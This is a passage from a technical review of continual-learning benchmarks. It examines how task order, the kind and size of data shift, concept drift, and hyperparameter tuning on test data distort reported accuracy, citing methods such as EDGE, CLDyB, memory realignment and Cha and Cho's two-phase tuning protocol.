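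Part of that figure is a loose approximation. They replace |Ω| by a quantity close to 100!, as if the order of classes inside a task mattered, and the exact count brings the bound down to about 10,800. The bigger trouble is that |Ω| appears in the formula at all. It enters through a union bound, a device for making many statements hold at the same time. The proof allows each of |Ω| "possible values" only a 1/|Ω| share of the permitted failure probability. But the theorem makes a single statement, about a single mean. Without the unnecessary step, what remains is the ordinary Hoeffding bound for averages of quantities between 0 and 1:

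L ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = 3.69 / 0.02 ≈ 185

This number is the same for 90 sequences or 10⁹², just as an opinion poll doesn't need a larger sample in a larger country.

Even 185 is a pessimistic estimate, because the bound allows for accuracies anywhere between 0% and 100%. With the standard deviation of 5.6 points that Nag and colleagues found, two random orders would put the estimated mean within 10 points of the true mean about 99% of the time. But a tolerance of 10 points is useless for comparing methods. Getting within one point with 95% confidence would take about 120 orders at that spread, and only 4 for a method with a standard deviation of one point. The number of orders worth running depends on how much the method's accuracy varies across orders, which a pilot of about ten orders would roughly show.

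According to a companion theorem, adding one very easy and one very hard sequence to the sample reduces the number of sequences required to about 50 when the accuracies of those two differ by 10 points. However, the theorem's formula gives about 180 with the same approximations. The reduction comes from assuming that all accuracies lie within those 10 points, and under that assumption the ordinary bound requires only two sequences. Including the two extreme sequences in the average also biases it, unless their accuracies are equally far above and below the true mean.

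None of this affects the enumeration, which does not depend on a theorem. That experiment covered all ninety possible sequences, and the usual three seeds missed most of the range. The theorems also concern the mean, and even an accurate mean would not show that EWC can drop to 12.5%.

The shape of the distribution matters for the same reason. Lai and colleagues call it near-Gaussian, but they tested for normality only after a Box-Cox transformation, which raises the accuracies to whatever power makes them look most normal. A power of 1 would leave the shape unchanged. For L2P on CIFAR-100 the best power was 11.9, a large correction for accuracies that range from 72% to 92%. The original accuracies therefore had a long tail of low values, and a mean with a symmetrical error bar would make bad task sequences look rarer than they are.

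### Building an easy and a hard sequence

Since a few random draws seldom include the extremes, Lai and colleagues construct them. Their protocol, EDGE, needs only the names of the classes. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, turns each name into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors serves as the similarity of the two classes. A sequence of N classes in K tasks then gets the score

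S = K / ((K−1)·N) · Σ Sim(c, c′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of classes c and c′ that belong to neighbouring tasks. A high S means that each task resembles the next.

In an example with four classes (apple, pear, bus and truck), the two fruits have a similarity of 0.9, as do the two vehicles, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.2. If one task contains the fruits and the other the vehicles, the similarities of the four pairs split between tasks sum to 0.8, and S is 0.4. If one task contains apple and bus and the other pear and truck, the sum is 2.2 and S is 1.1. EDGE treats the first sequence as hard and the second as easy, on the grounds that a large difference between consecutive tasks forces large parameter changes, which damage earlier skills.

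To build the hard sequence, EDGE clusters the classes by similarity and fills the K tasks from the clusters, keeping similar classes together as far as equal task sizes allow. It computes the average similarity between each pair of tasks, starts with the task least like all the others, and repeatedly appends the remaining task least like the last one. It repeats this process with coarser and finer clusters and keeps the sequence with the lowest S. For the easy sequence, it spreads similar classes over different tasks, starts with the task most like the others, and repeatedly appends the remaining task most like the last one. The experimenter trains on both sequences and one random sequence, then reports the mean and standard deviation of the three results. Building a sequence for 100 classes takes about half a second because it involves no training.

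The best evidence for EDGE comes from the bird dataset. L2P scored 58.5% on EDGE's hard sequence and 72.3% on its easy one. Lai and colleagues then ran L2P on 600 random sequences. Six scored below the hard sequence, with a minimum of 57.55%, and none scored above the easy one. For EASE, 4 of more than 400 random sequences scored below EDGE's hard sequence (84.29%) and one scored above its easy sequence (85.37%). The same hard sequence, built from class names, therefore ranked at about the first percentile for two quite different methods. Asking a language model to write a hard sequence worked much worse. After five rounds of feedback, which took about ten minutes, it produced a "hard" sequence on which L2P scored 67.0%, higher than the 62.6% it scored on the lowest of three random sequences.

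In the six-class enumeration, EDGE's estimates are good overall but uneven. EDGE found EWC's minimum on CIFAR-100 exactly, but estimated the maximum at 28.2% when it was 39.0%. For MEMO, a method that adds new network layers as it learns, the true minimum was 21.8%. EDGE estimated 35.7%, only slightly closer than random sampling's 36.5%. Lai and colleagues compare the protocols on four measures: the minimum, the maximum and two distances between the estimated and true distributions. EDGE is further from the truth than random sampling in seven of the 92 comparisons across the 23 combinations. One is the minimum for DER, another expanding network, on CIFAR-100. The true value was 16.8%, while random sampling estimated 24.2% and EDGE estimated 26.4%. Another is the Wasserstein distance to the true distribution for L2P on ImageNet-R, which was 1.74 points for EDGE and 1.59 for random sampling.

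Random sampling also catches up quickly when the aim is to describe the whole distribution. Five or six random sequences matched EDGE's three in the enumeration, and with ten to twenty the two approaches converged. EDGE is better at finding the extremes, which hundreds of random runs may miss.

The method depends on class names that describe appearance. On HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, similarities computed from the diagnostic names had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with similarities computed from the images. When a language model first expanded each name into a short visual description, the correlation rose to 0.65. On retinal photographs, where the labels are grades like "moderate" and "severe", it rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Someone testing a medical model would do better to check the similarities against images before trusting a "hard" sequence.

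### Searching against the methods themselves

EDGE fixes its sequences before any training, so every method gets the same ones. *CLDyB* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses each new task based on the learners' current weaknesses. It is meant to be a harder test for pre-trained models, whose scores on the standard benchmarks are close to saturation and may partly result from images seen in pre-training. It searches a pool of 26 datasets, with about 2.5 million images in 2,403 categories, and builds a sequence of ten tasks with twenty classes each, one task at a time.

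At each step it first assembles candidate tasks. It picks one class at random, adds the class that the current models find hardest to separate from it, and continues adding the class most similar to those already chosen until there are twenty. Repeating this gives many candidates. The search then groups the candidates by which models they trouble, and draws from all the groups so that one type of difficulty doesn't crowd out the rest. Finally, a Monte Carlo tree search tries out candidates by training on them and looking one task further ahead. It scores each one by

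reward = average forgetting − average accuracy just after learning

so a task earns a high reward if the models learn it badly or lose earlier tasks because of it. The winning task joins the sequence, all the models train on it, and the next step starts from their new state.

Chen and colleagues ran the search against five methods together and then tested four others on the resulting sequences. Averaged over all nine, final accuracy was 26% lower than on random sequences from the same pool, and retention was 9% lower. The four methods left out of the search also did badly, so the difficulty of the sequences is not due only to quirks in the five. The search also worked over 40 tasks and with a different pre-trained model.

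Chen and colleagues also compared how seven methods ranked on each benchmark with how they ranked on held-out datasets whose tasks came in random order. The rank correlation was 0.964 for the searched sequences and 0.643 for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R. This result is more surprising because, taken at face value, it means that a deliberately hard test predicts performance under ordinary conditions better than the standard tests do.

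Several things weaken that reading. Much of the difference is due to plain experience replay, which came last of the seven methods on both standard benchmarks but fourth on both the searched and the held-out sequences. Without it, the correlations are 0.94 and 0.77. The standard scores also come from the methods' original papers, while Chen and colleagues ran the other two tests themselves. A shared set-up alone would tend to make those two rankings agree. The comparison also leaves out random sequences from the 26-dataset pool, so we can't separate the effect of the search from the effect of using broader data. With only seven methods, I would treat the result as a good reason to doubt the standard rankings, but as weak evidence for hard orders in particular.

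Running the search against each method separately shows where each one is vulnerable. For LAE, which averages its weights over time, and AFEC, which uses a weight penalty, the search tended to pick tasks unlike one another. For plain experience replay and CLSER, another replay method, it picked similar tasks. The tree search takes a lot of computing because every candidate it explores requires more training.

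### Are similar neighbours easy or hard?

If the hard direction differs between methods, a single similarity rule can't find the worst order for all of them. The literature in fact contains two opposite rules. EDGE treats a sequence as hard when neighbouring tasks are unlike each other. To check whether their tree search was worth its cost, Chen and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule for making sequences hard, which always chose the task most similar to the earlier ones, and they credit this rule to Bell and Lawrence. (The full search found harder sequences.)

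*Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) supports Bell and Lawrence. It uses a linear model to derive two rules for a good order. The periphery-to-core rule puts the least typical tasks first and the most typical last. The max-path rule, which Bell and Lawrence had predicted, makes the path through the tasks as long as possible, so that consecutive tasks are dissimilar. Such an order would count as hard under EDGE. Both rules held for small image-classification networks.

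Differences in what the two sides tested may explain most of the conflict. The experiments behind the max-path rule were task-incremental, so the network never had to distinguish a class in one task from a similar class in another. EDGE's tests are class-incremental, which does require this. EDGE also changes which classes are grouped into each task, as well as the order of the tasks. Its supporting theorem, which also starts from a linear model, assumes that total similarity is fixed, so similarity between tasks can increase only if similarity within them decreases. That requires regrouping the classes, which a rule for ordering a given set of tasks cannot do.

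EDGE and CLDyB both make a task hard by filling it with similar classes. As the previous section noted, LwF also forgot more when similar classes shared a task. EDGE's hard sequences may be hard mainly because of this grouping, and very little because of task order. Lai and colleagues find that accuracy rises with S for most methods, but they pool all 90 sequences, so grouping and order vary together. The existing runs could be used to separate the two effects by comparing the six orders within each of the 15 groupings.

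S can't capture every effect of order. Reversing a sequence leaves S unchanged, but reversing the tasks in Korte and colleagues' teacher-student experiment changed which of them the network retained. Until someone separates these effects, similarity between successive tasks is useful for generating candidate hard orders, but determining whether a candidate is hard for a particular method requires training that method on it.

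### Worst cases and ordinary ones

How much weight to give hard task orders depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A company that will deploy one model once gets only one order, and good results on other orders won't help if the model does badly on that one. If failure would have serious consequences, the company should give the lowest accuracies more weight than the mean. Ordinary orders are more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether an idea generally helps. If the order is known in advance, as when a company has already scheduled the regions where it will launch a product, it makes sense to test that order and a few variations on it.

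It is hard to say which task orders are "ordinary". A random shuffle makes every sequence equally likely, but new classes in the world often arrive in related batches, such as a season's clothing or the birds of a newly surveyed region. EDGE's hard sequences, which put similar classes in the same task, may be closer to this than a shuffle is. Chen and colleagues likewise believe that their sequences, which mix similar and dissimilar tasks, resemble real streams. Neither team compares its sequences with records of how classes arrived in practice, so both claims are reasonable guesses.

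Averaging results from random and constructed orders together, as EDGE does, is a mistake. In the bird experiment, L2P's results over 600 random sequences spanned less than 15 points, which suggests a standard deviation of around 2.4 if the distribution is roughly normal. The standard deviation of EDGE's hard, random and easy results is at least 5.6, so using these three orders can make a method look more than twice as variable as it is. Using three random orders usually makes it look too stable. Reports would be clearer if they gave the mean and lowest result over the random orders and listed the result for the constructed hard order separately.

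The lowest score among many runs is partly due to bad luck in training, so the experimenter should repeat that task order with new random seeds before relying on the result. A search aimed at particular methods is also biased, because it selects sequences on which those methods fail. A new method that fails in other ways will therefore look better than it should. CLDyB's results for four methods outside its search are somewhat reassuring, but a fair comparison would run a new search that includes the new method.

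Hard orders don't necessarily change which method performs best. On ImageNet-R, the three random sequences ranked the six pre-trained methods correctly by worst case, even though they overstated CODA-Prompt's minimum by 20 points. On CIFAR-100, they swapped two methods whose true minimums were less than a point apart, while EDGE swapped two that were 7 points apart. When Lai and colleagues repeated the test with another six classes from CIFAR-100, random sampling misplaced four of the six methods, while EDGE misplaced none. On the full bird dataset, RanPAC and MOS, another pre-trained method, looked nearly equal under random orders. On EDGE's sequences, MOS had the higher maximum (90.2% to 89.9%) but the lower minimum (87.7% to 89.3%), so the choice between them depends on how much harm a bad order would do.

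Designers can also try to reduce the effect of task order. Nag and colleagues collect tasks into small groups, train on every order within a group, keep the best result, and merge it into a slower-changing model that holds the older knowledge. With six tasks in two groups of three, this reduces the 720 possible orders to at most 20 distinct outcomes. The standard deviation over orders fell by 33% to 68% on Split MNIST and by 17% to 21% on CIFAR-100. However, the method requires storing a whole group's data at once and training on it several times, which a strict version of continual learning forbids. The hospital that is not allowed to keep its records could not use this method, and would still have to test how its model performs under an unfavorable order.

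## Choosing the kind, size and suddenness of the shift

Task boundaries and task order determine when the data change. The experimenter also chooses what changes, by how much and how quickly. Standard benchmarks cover only a few combinations of these choices, so a good score on them is weak evidence about other kinds of shift.

### Five kinds of change

A data stream can shift in several ways, and a method that handles one can fail on another. New classes can appear. The inputs of a known class can change, as when a network that learned to recognize cats from pictures of kittens is shown adult cats. The correct label for the same input can change, and some classes can become more common and others rarer. An earlier task can also return, perhaps many times.

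S-Prompts, which trains a separate prompt for each task, targets streams whose inputs change while the classes stay the same, according to *CODA-Prompt*. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2024) tested it on streams of new classes in *One Size Fits All for Semantic Shifts*, it came last of six prompt methods on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R. Conversely, a method that does well on new classes can rank lower when inputs also change. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026) compared five replay methods on CIFAR-10 in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*. Strong experience replay came first when only new classes arrived, but fourth when the images of earlier classes changed as well.

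Labels can change when a system predicts which items a user will like and the user's taste changes. In 2021 Korycki and Krawczyk proposed a replay method for this case that decides whether stored examples need new labels. The method makes sense as long as the items themselves look the same. Ashrafee and colleagues point out that if a class changes its appearance instead, relabeling old examples may not help, and those examples still take up memory.

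A change in class frequencies can make a learner less accurate even if it forgets nothing. Suppose that 80% of patients with flu and 20% of patients with a cold have a fever, and a classifier must tell the two illnesses apart by fever alone. When 10% of patients have flu and the rest have colds, the best rule is always to answer "cold", because feverish colds (18% of all patients) outnumber feverish flu (8%). This rule is right 90% of the time. In an epidemic in which half the patients have flu, it is right only 50% of the time, while a rule that answers "flu" for every fever and "cold" otherwise would be right 80% of the time. Each illness still causes fever at the same rate, and a test on the earlier patients would show no forgetting.

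To study returning tasks, Kim and colleagues presented five tasks two, five or ten times each. With the largest of three pre-trained models, S-Prompts, which adds a new prompt at every return, scored 53.3%, 52.8% and 47.7%. LAE, which uses one set of prompts for all tasks, scored 52.3%, 54.1% and 52.3%, so it overtook S-Prompts when tasks returned more often. With both smaller models, S-Prompts stayed ahead throughout. On the middle-sized model, presenting each task ten times lowered LAE's score more than S-Prompts', to 35.4%.

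Real streams can combine these changes. *CODA-Prompt* includes a version of ImageNet-R in which both the classes and the image style differ between tasks, so that one task might contain clip art and the next paintings. Its method beat the previous best by up to 4.4 points on this harder test, so in this case its lead of up to 4.5 points on the usual benchmarks carried over.

### Measuring size and suddenness

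The size of a shift is how far the data move in total. Suddenness is how much of that movement happens at once. If A is the old distribution and B the new one, a simple transition between them is

Pₜ = (1 − wₜ) · A + wₜ · B

where w rises from 0 to 1. If w makes the whole rise from one batch to the next, the shift is abrupt. If it takes 100 equal steps, the shift is gradual, but its size is the same.

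The Wasserstein distance, which Filat and colleagues used to compare tasks, is a suitable measure of the size of a shift. For two equally long lists of numbers, it is the average gap between the numbers when both lists are sorted and paired in order. The distance from 1, 2, 3 is 5 to 6, 7, 8 and 50 to 51, 52, 53. In the transition above, each of the 100 steps covers one hundredth of the distance between A and B.

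Other measures are better for detecting a shift than for measuring its size. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares the share of each list that lies below a threshold, and takes the largest difference over all thresholds. It reaches its maximum of 1 once the lists stop overlapping, so it equals 1 in both examples.

The result also depends on what the experimenter measures. Scrambling an image's pixels leaves its average brightness unchanged, so a distance based on average brightness would be zero. A distance between inputs is also zero when only the labels change. Ashrafee and colleagues had a similar problem with photographs from different years. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the uncertainty of a network's predictions detected only about half of the shifts, while maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compared average internal features, detected nearly all of them.

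Benchmarks rarely quantify how similar their tasks are. Korte and colleagues reviewed 14 families of benchmarks, and the only quantitative measure of similarity they found was how much learning one task helps a particular reference learner with another. That measure depends on the learner as well as the data. For other benchmarks, designers name the type of change or, as in one study of language corpora, grade it as weak or strong.

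### When classes already learned change

The standard benchmarks contain no concept drift, so Ashrafee and colleagues built versions of four image datasets that include it. In these versions, classes the network has already learned return with altered images while new classes arrive. They divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes and introduced drift either once, at the third task, or twice, at the second and fourth. In the main experiments, they scrambled the returning images, trained networks from scratch and stored 500 or 5,000 examples for replay.

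The proposed remedy, adaptive memory realignment, checks each returning class for drift by comparing a pre-trained network's uncertainty on the stored and incoming examples. If the uncertainties differ enough, it replaces the stored examples of that class with new ones. Ordinary reservoir sampling updates the memory much more slowly. If a memory has sampled from 20,000 images and 20,000 changed ones then arrive, half of its old contents remain on average.

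The argument for deletion concerns the direction of the updates. Let G_old and G_new be the average gradients on the old and new versions of a class, and α the share of the memory that is up to date. Training on new data together with the memory then gives

G = (1 + α) · G_new + (1 − α) · G_old

If the two gradients have equal length and are perpendicular, the cosine between G and G_new is 0.71 when α is 0 and 1 when α is 1. The old examples pull the update away from the direction that suits the new images.

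These are the average final accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 stored examples, in percent. The last three columns all have two drifts.

| Method | No drift | No adaptation | Memory realignment | Full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong experience replay | 69.2 | 34.0 | 59.1 | 63.5 |
| ER-ACE | 68.8 | 32.4 | 65.3 | 61.3 |
| CLSER | 66.9 | 36.3 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Plain replay | 66.2 | 36.1 | 65.3 | 63.2 |
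| DER++ | 65.2 | 35.3 | 64.2 | 64.1 |

Drift cut every method's accuracy roughly in half, and the two methods that had been most accurate became the least accurate. Realignment recovered most of the loss with fewer labels than full relearning, which uses all the new examples of each changed class. In the single-drift version of this experiment, realignment used 1,250 labelled images per class instead of 5,000.

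However, the methods in the column without adaptation probably failed on scrambled images because they had never trained on any, so their scores do not show that replay methods are slow to unlearn. By Ashrafee and colleagues' count, an unadapted method receives no labelled examples of the changed images. After the second drift, six of the ten classes have changed. A learner that classified the other four perfectly and got every changed image wrong would score 40%, and all five methods score a little below that. The change in ranking may therefore favour methods that do well on recent classes, whatever happens to the older ones.

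Realignment both supplies new examples and removes old ones, so the results in the table combine the two effects. A fairer comparison would add the same new examples to the memory of an unadapted method without deleting the old versions. The test data also include only the new versions. Deleting the kitten examples would do harm in an application where kittens and adult cats both keep appearing, and Ashrafee and colleagues list this among the risks.

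To measure the effect of natural drift, models trained on CLEAR-10 photographs from about 2004 and 2005 were tested on photographs of the returning classes from about 2012 to 2014. With plain replay, accuracy fell only from 45.0% to 44.3%. Realignment then raised it to 51.5%. Most of that 7.2-point gain can't be recovery from drift, because drift had lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. Additional or more varied examples of the old classes more likely explain it.

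The choice of scrambling also made the main results look worse than most alternatives would have. Plain replay with 5,000 stored examples scored 65.8% on CIFAR-10 without drift, and these percentages after two drifts of other kinds:

| Change to returning images | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 66.6 | 66.0 | 60.9 |
| Shot noise | 63.1 | 55.5 | 48.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 50.8 | 38.1 | 35.8 |
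| Rotation | 49.3 | 45.1 | 45.5 |
| Scrambling | 45.9 | 36.4 | 36.0 |

Ashrafee and colleagues used the strongest scrambling in all the main experiments because it produced the largest effect. That is reasonable for testing a remedy, but it gives little indication of how much a typical change would reduce performance. A benchmark without drift overstates robustness by about 30 points if later images are scrambled, but by almost nothing if they are mildly blurred.

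Realignment can also lower accuracy when the memory is small. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, 500 slots hold two or three examples per class. With that memory, strong experience replay scored 10.7% after two drifts without adaptation and 7.3% with realignment. With 5,000 slots, realignment helped all five methods. A larger memory can still be better even though drift takes more points away from methods that use one. On CIFAR-10, plain replay lost 30 points with 5,000 stored examples and 5 with 500, but it started much higher with the larger memory and finished at 36.1% instead of 29.3%.

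### A few pixels in one class

A shift can also be tiny and affect only one class. Guo, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Out-of-distribution forgetting*, trained networks on the ten handwritten digits one at a time. They set four pixels in a corner to a faint grey in 90% of the training images of the digit 3, then tested on unmarked images. One method they used was OWM, which restricts updates to directions that should leave earlier responses intact.

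Just after the network trained on the digit 3, its accuracy on clean 3s was 92.9% if the training data included the marked images and 99.5% if it didn't. After training on all ten digits, the figures were 51.9% and 89.3%. Most of the loss from the marked images therefore appeared as the network learned later digits. When Guo and colleagues trained a network on all ten digits together, the same marks made almost no difference, so the order of training is part of the cause.

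Their explanation is that the mark becomes a useful clue for recognising a 3, so the method protects the network's response to marked 3s while later digits overwrite the features that clean 3s depend on. With a different kind of subtle alteration, accuracy on 3s fell from 88.6% to 50.6% when the network learned 5, and dropped sharply again when it learned 8. In a separate network's feature map, clean 3s overlapped more with 5s and 8s than with other digits.

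Average final accuracy would hide most of this loss. Only the digit 3 is affected, so a drop of 37 points there lowers the mean over ten digits by less than 4 points. An experimenter who tested on images with the same mark might miss the problem altogether.

Results for other methods and datasets were less uniform. On CIFAR-10, AOP, another method that constrains updates, lost 32 points on the affected class, while plain replay lost 8 and DER++ lost 4, though results varied by several points between runs. Only 50% of the class was marked for the replay methods, so the comparison does not show that replay is safer. CN-DPM, which gives tasks separate parameters, lost no accuracy, but it scored only 45.9% on that class, compared with 80.8% for DER++ with the marks.

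The marked class's position in the stream also mattered. For iCaRL on CIFAR-100, marking the second of 100 classes increased the fall in accuracy after learning by about 17 points. Marking the fiftieth increased it by about 4 points, and marking the ninetieth by 1 point, well within the variation between runs. The 2023 result is good evidence that a small shift early in a stream can do delayed damage, but weak evidence that small shifts usually do.

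It also shows why pixel distance is a poor measure of how harmful a shift is. The mark changed 4 of 784 pixels and ruined OWM's performance on one digit. In the 2026 experiments on drift, strong blur changed whole images and lowered plain replay's score by 5 points. The methods and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the size of a change clearly needn't match its effect on a learner.

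### Similar and dissimilar tasks

Kim and colleagues varied how much successive tasks have in common. They call their sequences mild, abrupt and varying, but they use "abrupt" to mean a large difference in subject matter. All their sequences switch suddenly from one task to the next, so in this report's terms they compare small and large shifts that are equally sudden.

The small shifts came from randomly dividing CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R into tasks. For the large shifts, each task was a different dataset from a collection of 19. LAE beat S-Prompts by 4.2 points on ImageNet-R and 1.4 on CIFAR-100, but S-Prompts beat LAE by 4.1 points on the 19 datasets. Similar tasks benefit from shared prompts, but separate prompts prevent interference between dissimilar ones. Someone who had tested only on the two standard benchmarks would have chosen the wrong method for the 19 datasets. In a later search,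 Chen and colleagues also found LAE vulnerable to dissimilar tasks.

These sequences differ in their images, classes and amounts of data as well as in similarity. A cleaner comparison used the same 19 datasets throughout and let tasks share 25%, 50% or 75% of their examples. As the overlap grew, the lead of S-Prompts shrank from 1.3 points to 1.0 and then 0.1. This trend fits the explanation, though the standard errors were around half a point for each method.

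The paper's own method, AdaPromptCL, gives each group of similar tasks a shared prompt and regroups the tasks if it finds a better arrangement as new ones arrive. It ended with one group on ImageNet-R and 18 on the 19 datasets. Its accuracy was within a point of LAE's on the small shifts and 1.6 points above S-Prompts' on the large ones, so one method can do well on both.

### Splitting the data without any shift

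Not all of the accuracy lost on a benchmark is due to the shift. A continual learner also has to train on one portion of the data at a time and can't return to earlier portions, which would lower accuracy even if nothing changed. Lee and Storkey (2023), in *Chunking*, isolated this effect by dividing each dataset into ten portions with the same number of examples of every class and training on the portions one after another. Everything else matched the usual test, in which each of the ten tasks has different classes.

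They ran DER++, a replay method, in both versions and compared it with ordinary training on all the data at once.

| Dataset | All data at once | Ten portions, no shift | Ten tasks, new classes | Share of the loss without shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 73.7% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 50% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 60.6% | 50.5% | 39.0% | 47% |

On CIFAR-100, for example, the total loss is 20.7 points, and 10.4 of those points remain when there is no shift. Attributing the whole loss to changing classes would overstate the effect of the shift by a factor of two.

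The share of the loss that remains without shift depends heavily on the method, however. DER++ had 2,000 stored examples on CIFAR-100, which already reduced the damage from the shift. With only 100, it scored 16.3% on the ten tasks. If its accuracy without shift stayed near 63%, the share would be about 18%. "Around half" therefore fairly describes a strong replay method with a large memory, but not continual learning in general.

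On data without shift, the methods that Lee and Storkey tested did roughly as well as plain training. The exceptions were replay methods on very small portions, where the memory effectively enlarged each portion. Plain training fitted every portion perfectly, but its accuracy on those examples soon fell to the level of its test accuracy. Lee and Storkey call this forgetting. The usual accuracy matrix would not show it, because every portion has the same distribution and accuracy on held-out images rises as training continues.

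Averaging the network's weights from the end of each portion improved accuracy by 4 to 12 points in the tests with the smallest portions. It also helped in most tests with shift, raising plain replay's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 11.8% to 24.2%. Uneven class frequencies between portions had no significant effect.

Jhajj and Lin's knowledge-graph experiment partly tests this on other data. Shuffling the facts before dividing them into tasks removed nearly all the shift and reduced forgetting under plain training to about a fifth of its original level. EWC didn't help with the shuffled facts either.

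### Does suddenness itself do harm?

The evidence doesn't establish that abrupt changes in the data cause networks to forget on standard benchmarks. In most benchmarks with abrupt shifts, the learner also receives each task in a single block and can go over it many times. Among the 14 families, Korte and colleagues found no benchmark that varies suddenness on the same stream while holding fixed how experience is grouped and repeated. Their selection is illustrative, so a suitable test may exist elsewhere.

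Benchmarks differ in how suddenly the data change and whether they arrive in blocks. CLEAR presents slowly changing photographs in blocks. CLAD-C, an autonomous driving benchmark that Verwimp and colleagues published in 2023, has six classes of object. The learner receives the data once, in chronological order, with no task labels or boundaries. The classes and the surroundings both change, sometimes gradually and sometimes suddenly, so CLAD-C has sudden changes without blocks. But it has no version with the sudden changes smoothed out, and comparing it with CLEAR would mix the effect of suddenness with the effects of different images, classes and training.

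Korte and colleagues' teacher-student experiment also doesn't separate the effects of total change and change per task, because moving the teacher further increased both.

Suddenness alone is not enough to cause large losses, since mild blur and the jump of roughly eight years on CLEAR-10 both arrived at once and did little harm. The results with increasing noise show that size matters when suddenness stays the same. It remains unclear whether the same large change would do less damage if it came slowly.

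A gradual shift could be easier or harder to handle than a sudden one. When old and new data are mixed during the transition, the old examples keep appearing and act like replay. That would help retention, but through repetition rather than the slowness itself. Methods that wait for a drift detector might do worse with gradual shifts, because the signal is weaker at each step. Ashrafee and colleagues expect this of their own method, although their test on dated photographs jumped straight from the early years to the late ones.

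The missing experiment could start with 10,000 daytime photographs of roads, each randomly assigned one of 100 brightness levels, from 100 (full daylight) to 1 (near darkness). One learner sees the levels in order from 100 down to 1. The other sees levels 51 up to 100, then 50 down to 1. Both learners see the same images, each level appears in a single stretch, and the second half of the stream is identical, but only the second learner gets a 50-level jump at the midpoint.

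Reversing the first half also changes which brightness levels are most recent when the dark images begin. The experimenter should therefore average accuracy over all the levels in that half, and add a third order that shuffles the images within each half. Running every order twice, once with each batch used a single time and once with each batch used ten times in a row, would show whether repetition changes the effect. The experimenter could also vary the size of the jump by narrowing the range of brightness. If both orders with a jump led to more forgetting than the smooth one, both with and without repetition, suddenness would be a much more credible cause.

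## Setting the tuning, memory and starting model

Before a run starts, the experimenter also chooses the method's settings, how much it may store, and which network it starts from. Each of these choices can give the method an advantage it wouldn't have in deployment, even if the data stream is realistic.

### Tuning on the test sequence

Most methods have hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate or the weight λ in EWC. According to *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (2024), researchers most commonly choose them by training over the whole stream with each candidate setting and keeping the one with the best final accuracy on held-out data. A learner in use can't do this because it goes through its stream only once. *Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization for Continual Learning Scenarios* (2024) argues that the practice also violates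 the field's main assumption that data from earlier tasks are no longer available.

Suppose a developer tries a weak and a strong penalty on a sequence of ten tasks. After two tasks, the weak penalty averages 85% and the strong one 80%. After all ten, the weak one averages 50% and the strong one 62%. A developer who sees the results for the whole sequence before choosing picks the strong penalty and reports 62%, while one who has to choose after two tasks picks the weak penalty and ends up with 50%. The 12-point difference comes from knowing how long the sequence is and how its later tasks affect the network.

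Picking the best of many settings also inflates a score through luck. If 30 settings are equally good and each measured accuracy has an independent standard error of half a point, the one that scores highest will look about one point better than it is. A separate test set removes this error, but *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (Cha and Cho, 2024) lists several well-known papers that tuned directly on the test data.

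### Carrying the settings to a second dataset

Cha and Cho propose a protocol with two phases. In the first, the experimenter draws 30 random combinations of settings for a method, trains the method with each combination on five class orders of one dataset, and selects the combination with the highest harmonic mean of final accuracy and accuracy averaged over all stages. In the second, the experimenter trains the method with the selected settings on five class orders of another dataset, and only these results are used to evaluate the method. Both phases have the same number of tasks and classes per task.

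They first applied this to networks trained from scratch, using two non-overlapping sets of 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives some of the results for ten tasks, in percent. The "standard" settings are the defaults in a widely used software toolbox.

| Method | Final, standard settings, first set | Final, tuned, first set | Final, second set | Average over stages, tuned, first set | Average over stages, second set |
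|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiC | 39.6 | 54.2 | 58.8 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| WA | 53.3 | 54.7 | 59.9 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| PODNet | 46.7 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| DER | 62.0 | 63.3 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 77.1 |
| FOSTER | 60.7 | 58.4 | 61.5 | 72.0 | 68.4 |
| MEMO | 59.6 | 57.9 | 61.9 | 71.3 | 71.4 |

Cha and Cho conclude that FOSTER and MEMO, the newest methods in the table, do much worse than older methods on the second set, but this depends on the measure. In accuracy averaged over stages, FOSTER fell from second place to last of the six. In final accuracy, both methods stayed ahead of BiC, WA and PODNet. DER, which adds a new network for every task (and is unrelated to the replay method DER++), came first on both measures.

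The results also don't show that tuning inflated the scores on the first set, since all six methods had a higher final accuracy on the second, which may be easier. Measuring any inflation would require tuning each method on the second set as well and comparing the two scores.

Much of FOSTER's apparent advantage over PODNet and BiC came from those older methods having worse settings. With the standard settings, FOSTER led PODNet by 14 points and BiC by 21 in final accuracy. After an equal search for every method's settings, its leads were 3 and 4 points.

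However, thirty draws is a small search. FOSTER has 13 settings to choose, compared with 7 for plain replay, and the search chose a combination that scored slightly below the standard one on the protocol's own criterion (64.5 against 65.0). The newer methods may therefore have done poorly partly because they are hard to tune, which is still a drawback for users.

### One method that depended on its tuning data

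The clearest evidence comes from methods that adapt a pre-trained network. Cha and Cho tuned the settings of six such methods twice, once on half the classes of ImageNet-R and once on half the bird species in CUB. They then tested both versions on the other half of ImageNet-R, split into ten tasks of ten classes. These two columns of final accuracies differ only in the settings used.

| Method | Tuned on ImageNet-R | Tuned on birds |
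|---|---|---|
| L2P | 70.4% | 70.1% |
| DualPrompt | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| CODA-Prompt | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| ADAM | 72.8% | 72.7% |
| RanPAC | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| EASE | 78.3% | 63.4% |

EASE dropped by 15 points, from second place to last, while none of the other five methods lost more than 2 points. A score obtained with well-matched tuning data would therefore badly overstate how well EASE would perform for a user with different data, but it would overstate the other methods' performance little, if at all.

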